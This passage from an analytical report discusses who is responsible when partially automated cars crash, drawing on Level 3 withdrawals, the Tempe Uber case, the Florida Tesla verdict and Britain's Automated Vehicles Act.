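This order is for finding a lasting solution. If people are already driving the car when the deficit is discovered, the company should start with the most drastic remedies. It can switch off or restrict the function immediately, and restore it when a less drastic remedy has passed the test. Otherwise owners bear the risk during the months that engineers spend redesigning a display.

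### Why carmakers paused Level 3

Three carmakers have recently withdrawn or shelved Level 3 systems, but this does not necessarily mean that ordinary drivers cannot manage them. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). In January 2026, electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. BMW then dropped Personal Pilot L3 from its updated 7 Series, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

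These systems were expensive for what they did. BMW charged €6,000 for one that worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. Drive Pilot eventually reached 95 km/h in Germany. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that in the United States it worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.

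Commentators have run several explanations together, but only some of them concern what drivers can do.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Does it concern human limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little demand to make a profit | BMW's head of research and development, quoted by S&P Global | No |
| High cost and complex validation | Stellantis, as reported by S&P Global | Mostly no |
| Narrow operating conditions | Carmakers, as reported by Bazilinskyy and colleagues | Partly |
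| Frequent take-over requests and trouble keeping drivers engaged | Bazilinskyy and colleagues | **Yes** |
| A handover problem that companies "managed rather than solved" | TechInsights, a market analyst | **Yes** |

The companies' stated reasons are about money and usefulness, while the claims about human limits come from outside the companies. Bazilinskyy and colleagues write that human-factors challenges contributed to the setbacks, but their experiment studied eight driving assessors and did not examine how the companies made their decisions. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's explanation leaves out the handover problem. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* notes that the car has to keep driving safely for several seconds while the driver gets ready. These arguments are plausible, but none shows that owners failed to take over.

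Human limits can still raise costs, because giving the driver enough notice may require more expensive sensors. If the designers keep the speed low to avoid that cost, the system becomes less useful and fewer people buy it. The time people take to resume driving may therefore indirectly explain some of the poor demand. The system's other limits, such as the need for daylight, probably reflect what the sensors can do.

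The companies' choice of replacement is strong evidence that they did not withdraw Level 3 mainly to spare drivers a task they could not do. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes the Mercedes replacement as "Level 2++", a marketing term for an advanced Level 2 system, intended to help with driving from door to door. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system it replaces, let drivers check their phones provided they could take over within ten seconds of a request. The replacement may be cheaper and work on many more roads, but it depends on sustained monitoring by the driver, which people do badly.

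The pauses may also be temporary. BMW says it would pursue Level 3 again if a viable business model emerges, and cheaper sensors could make one viable even if drivers get no better at taking over. Before these systems return, regulators should ask for records from the cars already on the road. The most useful figures would be how many take-over requests drivers answered in time, how long the slowest 1% took, and how often a car had to stop by itself.

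## Assigning responsibility to controllers, companies and designers

A carmaker that learns before launch that ordinary drivers cannot supervise a function can redesign or withhold it. If it sells the function anyway, the public may not learn of the problem until after a crash, when a court has to decide whether to blame the driver, the company or both.

### Why the requirement has to come first

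The argument for setting knowledge and capacity requirements in advance has five steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Automation can take away either of these. A driver may not know that her car ignores stationary lorries, or she may know it and get one second's notice.
3. Nobody can give her the missing knowledge or control after the crash.
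4. A company or regulator can do so beforehand, by keeping the system switched off until somebody has both.
5. If that person then causes harm through carelessness, it is fair to hold her answerable.

Anyone who skips the fourth step can also be held responsible. A manager who launches a function without checking whether drivers can supervise it has months to think and the power to say no. She can fairly be blamed because she had, or could easily have obtained, the knowledge and control that the driver lacked.

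The argument does not imply that someone is at fault for every crash. If a trained and attentive driver meets a hazard that nobody could have foreseen, nobody is at fault, as in Matthias's example of a technician steering a vehicle on Mars. The argument also fails if the requirement is not met in practice, because signing a form does not give a driver more time to respond.

### Four kinds of responsibility

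People want more than blame after a crash. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility that automation can weaken. The last column of the table applies this distinction to knowledge and capacity requirements.

| Kind | What it means | Example of a gap | What the requirement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | No individual could have predicted or prevented an avoidable crash | Somebody has the knowledge and control that make blame fair |
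| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis | The user knows the system well enough to explain why she relied on it |
| Public accountability | Justifying official decisions to a body that can question and judge them | A private contractor's programmers make choices that officials used to make | An official understands the system too |
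| Active responsibility | Preventing harm and promoting shared goals beforehand | A manager considers only the technical benefits | People know their duties and have the means to carry them out |

Active responsibility comes closest to what knowledge and capacity requirements demand. It can fail because people do not realise that they have a duty, or because they know their duty but lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. Teaching the law would not help the soldiers in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example, who know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

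The knowledge and capacity requirement contributes least to public accountability, which also depends on someone having the power to demand answers. Senator Markey, for example, could not make the robotaxi companies reveal how often their cars need help.

A measure that addresses one kind of responsibility can leave others unaddressed. A no-fault scheme, for example, compensates crash victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such schemes may draw attention away from prevention, and that a rich company can simply pay. They also doubt that explainable AI would be enough, because an explanation may reach only a few experts, long after the event. Victims still need the money, so the weaknesses of no-fault schemes are a reason to add other measures to them.

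### The moral crumple zone

A requirement meant to make blame fair can also make it easier to blame someone unfairly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator for the behaviour of an automated system she had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

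One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been "a minor incident". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the trouble.

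Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The two control sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel that the other was doing the opposite. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

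Elish also says that pilots are blamed partly because an American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. If the pilot gets that time and still crashes, the autopilot is considered to have worked and the failure is attributed to the pilot.

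The ten seconds' notice in UN Regulation No. 157 could have the same effect. A carmaker could tell a court that its driver had the approved notice and failed to use it, even if a quarter of ordinary drivers would have failed too.

Elish's evidence shows that this can happen, but not how often. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea and studied public perceptions more than legal liability. In her counterexample from the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered none. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months studying the causes. This suggests that companies and police forces should not comment on whether the operator was at fault until someone has examined the design.

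### Matching duties to ability

The obvious reply to Elish is Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. If a company gives a controller a duty that breaks this rule, the company should be responsible for any harm the mismatch causes.

The reply applies well to Three Mile Island. The operators had a duty to keep the core cool but lacked the instruments to tell whether it was. Those who designed and ran the plant should therefore answer for most of the damage. The reply is harder to apply to Flight 447. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, and recovering from a stall is a basic skill. But two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and the warnings discouraged the correct move. It would be fair to assign some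 fault to the pilots and the rest to those who designed the warnings and planned the training.

Applying the rule requires evidence of what people can do, which the company usually holds. The company should therefore have to show that a sample of ordinary users could perform the task. If it never tested this, a court could reasonably presume that the task was too hard. Without this presumption, a company would do better in court by not testing.

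This need not excuse reckless drivers, though carmakers object that it would. Blaming one party does not require blaming another less. A driver who watches a film at the wheel is fully to blame for doing so, and a company that knew many drivers would do this is to blame for leaving the function without safeguards against it. Civil courts have to divide the damages between them, so they appear to be dividing a fixed amount of blame.

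Assigning responsibility to a company also requires distinguishing between the people within it. An engineer who reported the danger and was overruled had the knowledge but not the authority to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would hold a manager culpable for putting a car on the road when she knew that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. They consider the case against developers more controversial because developers have less power over such decisions.

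### Do responsibility gaps exist?

Some philosophers think the problem is old or exaggerated. Simpson and Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for autonomous machines, provided the machines reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each individual, and fail as rarely as technically feasible.

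Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable. But they object that engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges, while the standard for AI is still disputed. If "technically feasible" sets the limit, the industry's own experts will decide when the industry is blameless. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion of what is reasonable. This objection about who sets the standard is persuasive, but it does not refute the idea that a blameless accident can be tolerable.

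*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges the pessimists to explain when such gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them. Matthias's answer to the first question was that they arise because nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. But a person can know that a machine is unpredictable. If a commander knows this and still sends such a weapon into a town full of civilians, he has made an informed decision, and people can blame him for it. A gap remains only if using the machine was reasonable despite the uncertainty, and that case is close to the bridge example.

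*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. "Control misalignment" would be a good name for the motorway problem, where the engineers decided what the car would brake for and the driver had to deal with the result.

For the accidents in this report, the critics are largely right. Somebody at Boeing knew how powerful MCAS had become, and Uber's managers knew that they had put only one person in each car. The danger in these cases was blaming the wrong person, or only one of several people responsible. The requirement is still useful here, mainly for matching blame to knowledge and control.

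### Is one knowledgeable person enough?

The tracing condition's demand for at least one person with the right understanding faces several objections.

Such a person may be powerless. For example, a company could appoint a well-trained "responsible officer" who understands every limit of the car but cannot delay its launch. She would meet the condition if it were read carelessly, and she could easily become a crumple zone, blamed for a launch she had no power to prevent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's version also requires her to have the capacity to comply with her role, which an assessor should take to include the authority to stop the launch.

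Harm can also result from many small faults, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Suppose ten people each take one shortcut, and no single shortcut would have caused a crash. It would be unfair to blame one of them for everything just because she was knowledgeable. Organisations can create this problem without AI, but automated driving involves more parties, including software suppliers, mapping firms and the agencies that license drivers.

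The words "at least one" also mean that the condition can be met while everybody else remains ignorant. For example, one engineer might understand the braking system while a million drivers wrongly believe that the car will stop. One person with this knowledge may be enough to assign blame, but safety requires that everyone with a task have the knowledge and means to do it.

These objections do not refute the tracing condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed as necessary but not sufficient. However, a regulator that used the condition as its only test would approve systems it should reject.

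### The Tempe prosecution

Prosecutors charged only the operator over the Tempe crash. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

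Even before the charge, Elish wrote that a moral crumple zone was forming. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief had told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

The operator does not fit the definition perfectly, because she had the training and time to respond. Arizona law defines endangerment as reckless conduct, meaning that the person is aware of a serious risk and disregards it. Given her training, it is easy to believe that she was aware of the risk, so some punishment was fair.

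It was unfair that Uber's managers escaped examination, because they had far more time to make their decisions than the operator had to react. The prosecutor cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the missing safety plan, the neglected recordings and the decision to remove the second operator. Because the operator pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which her lawyers could have put the managers' decisions before a jury.

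Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber, which chose to test unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona, which wanted to attract technology companies, also have some initial culpability and owe the public an explanation. The claim about Uber is strong. Arizona's culpability depends on what its officials knew about the tests, but they owed an explanation regardless.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

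A civil jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding a cruise control setting of 45 mph (72 km/h).

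McGee admitted that he had not driven safely, and Tesla argued that this made him the sole cause of the collision. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed in June 2025 and sent the main claims to trial. She wrote that his conduct did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that "he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision" (Stempel, 2025).

Two of the claims match requirements that earlier sections derived from the driver's task:

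- **Warnings.** The manual's warnings appeared unambiguous, but the plaintiffs argued that they were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) recounts. Drivers had to find them in a manual on the car's touchscreen.
- **Design.** Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a jury could find the design defective because drivers could switch Autopilot on outside the roads it was meant for, including the two-lane road where McGee crashed.

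In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Insurance Journal (2026) lists awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two together. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of the victims' losses, which the jury put at about $129 million. McGee had settled separately.

More than 80% of the $243 million is therefore punishment for Tesla's conduct rather than compensation for its share of the harm. If an appeal court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.6 million, which is less than the $60 million the plaintiffs had offered to settle for, according to Fortune (2025).

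Giving the driver the larger share seems right, because he chose to look away and knew he was pressing the accelerator. Tesla's share is also defensible, because he might not have bent down if he had known the car would not stop. Still, the percentages are one jury's judgment and not a measurement that other courts can apply.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. A manufacturers' association argued there that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have money at stake. In November Tesla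 was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the result may change.

Few such cases reach a jury. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the company also settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash that involved Full Self-Driving. A settlement compensates the family, usually sooner than a trial would, but it leaves the gap in accountability open because nobody has to explain in public why the car behaved as it did.

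### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

British law tries to assign responsibility before a crash happens. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, after the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had worked on the problem for several years. Under the Act, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company must then take responsibility for how the car drives for as long as the authorisation lasts.

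While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge her with offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She remains responsible for matters like insurance, and she must stay fit to drive. If the car asks her to take over, her immunity lasts until the end of the transition period, after which she is again responsible as a driver.

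This would create a crumple zone if the period were too short, so the Act also sets conditions for authorisation that match the user's duties to her ability. The user must be able to perceive the request, the period must be long enough for her to get ready, and the car must deal safely with a user who does not respond. The value of these conditions will depend on how many seconds regulators accept and whose reactions they measure.

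Companies face fines and can lose their authorisation. A company that gives regulators false safety information, or withholds it, commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Anyone who markets an unauthorised car in a way that could make people think it drives itself also commits an offence. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame. Under a 2018 law, the insurer first pays the victims of a self-driving car and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

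A company that tells the regulator everything and still builds a poor car will mostly face regulatory penalties, so a death may lead to no conviction. That is better than convicting a passenger who was doing what the design allowed, though some victims' families will find it hard to accept.

Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. The detailed rules must be made before the Act is fully implemented, and motorists cannot rely on the immunity until its provisions are in force and the government has authorised their car. The immunity will never cover a Level 2 system, because a person has to monitor that system, so a driver in McGee's position would still be an ordinary driver under British law.

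### One crash with three different drivers

The motorway crash shows how these principles apply. A Level 2 car is travelling at 110 km/h, and a lorry has broken down in its lane. In the first two versions, the lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² after a 1.5-second delay stops about 26 metres short of it.

| Driver | What happens | The driver's blame | The company's blame |
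|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and able | She knows the car may not brake, but is reading a message | **High** | Some, if the car let her read for long |
| Uninformed | She watches the road, waits three seconds for the car to brake, and hits the lorry at 55 km/h | Depends on why she did not know | **High**, if it misled her or hid the limit |
| Informed, with no time | A van ahead swerves away and exposes the lorry 40 metres in front of her | None, unless she chose to follow too closely | Depends on what the engineers could have foreseen |

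The informed driver could have foreseen and prevented the crash. She is in much the same position as the Tempe operator, and a criminal court could fairly convict her. A civil jury might still assign the company a share of the liability if its monitoring system had not responded to her inattention for half a minute.

The uninformed driver did what she believed was right. If the carmaker had offered her a short lesson on the limit and she had let her son click through it for her, her ignorance would be her own fault, but if the car's name suggested that it drove itself and the manual made the limit hard to find, the company would be mainly to blame. The Florida claim about inaccessible warnings suggests that a person is "in a position to understand", in the tracing condition's sense, only if the information reaches her in a form she can be expected to use.

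The driver with no time had 1.3 seconds before impact and hit the lorry before she could begin to brake. She knew the limit and was watching the road, and more training would not have helped her. She could bear some blame if she had set the cruise control to the shortest following distance. If the car chose the distance itself, the engineers should explain why it left so little room, since they could have foreseen that a vehicle ahead might move aside and reveal a stationary one. If a careful driver in a manual car would also have crashed, perhaps nobody in the car or at the carmaker is to blame, and investigators should ask why the lorry was standing there without a warning.

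A clause in the manual telling drivers to be ready to intervene at all times would not change what the third driver could do, and would only let the company quote it against her. If the car had been self-driving under the British Act, all three drivers would have immunity for the way it drove, unless they had ignored a request to take over until the transition period ended. The company would have to explain to the regulator why its car had driven into a lorry.
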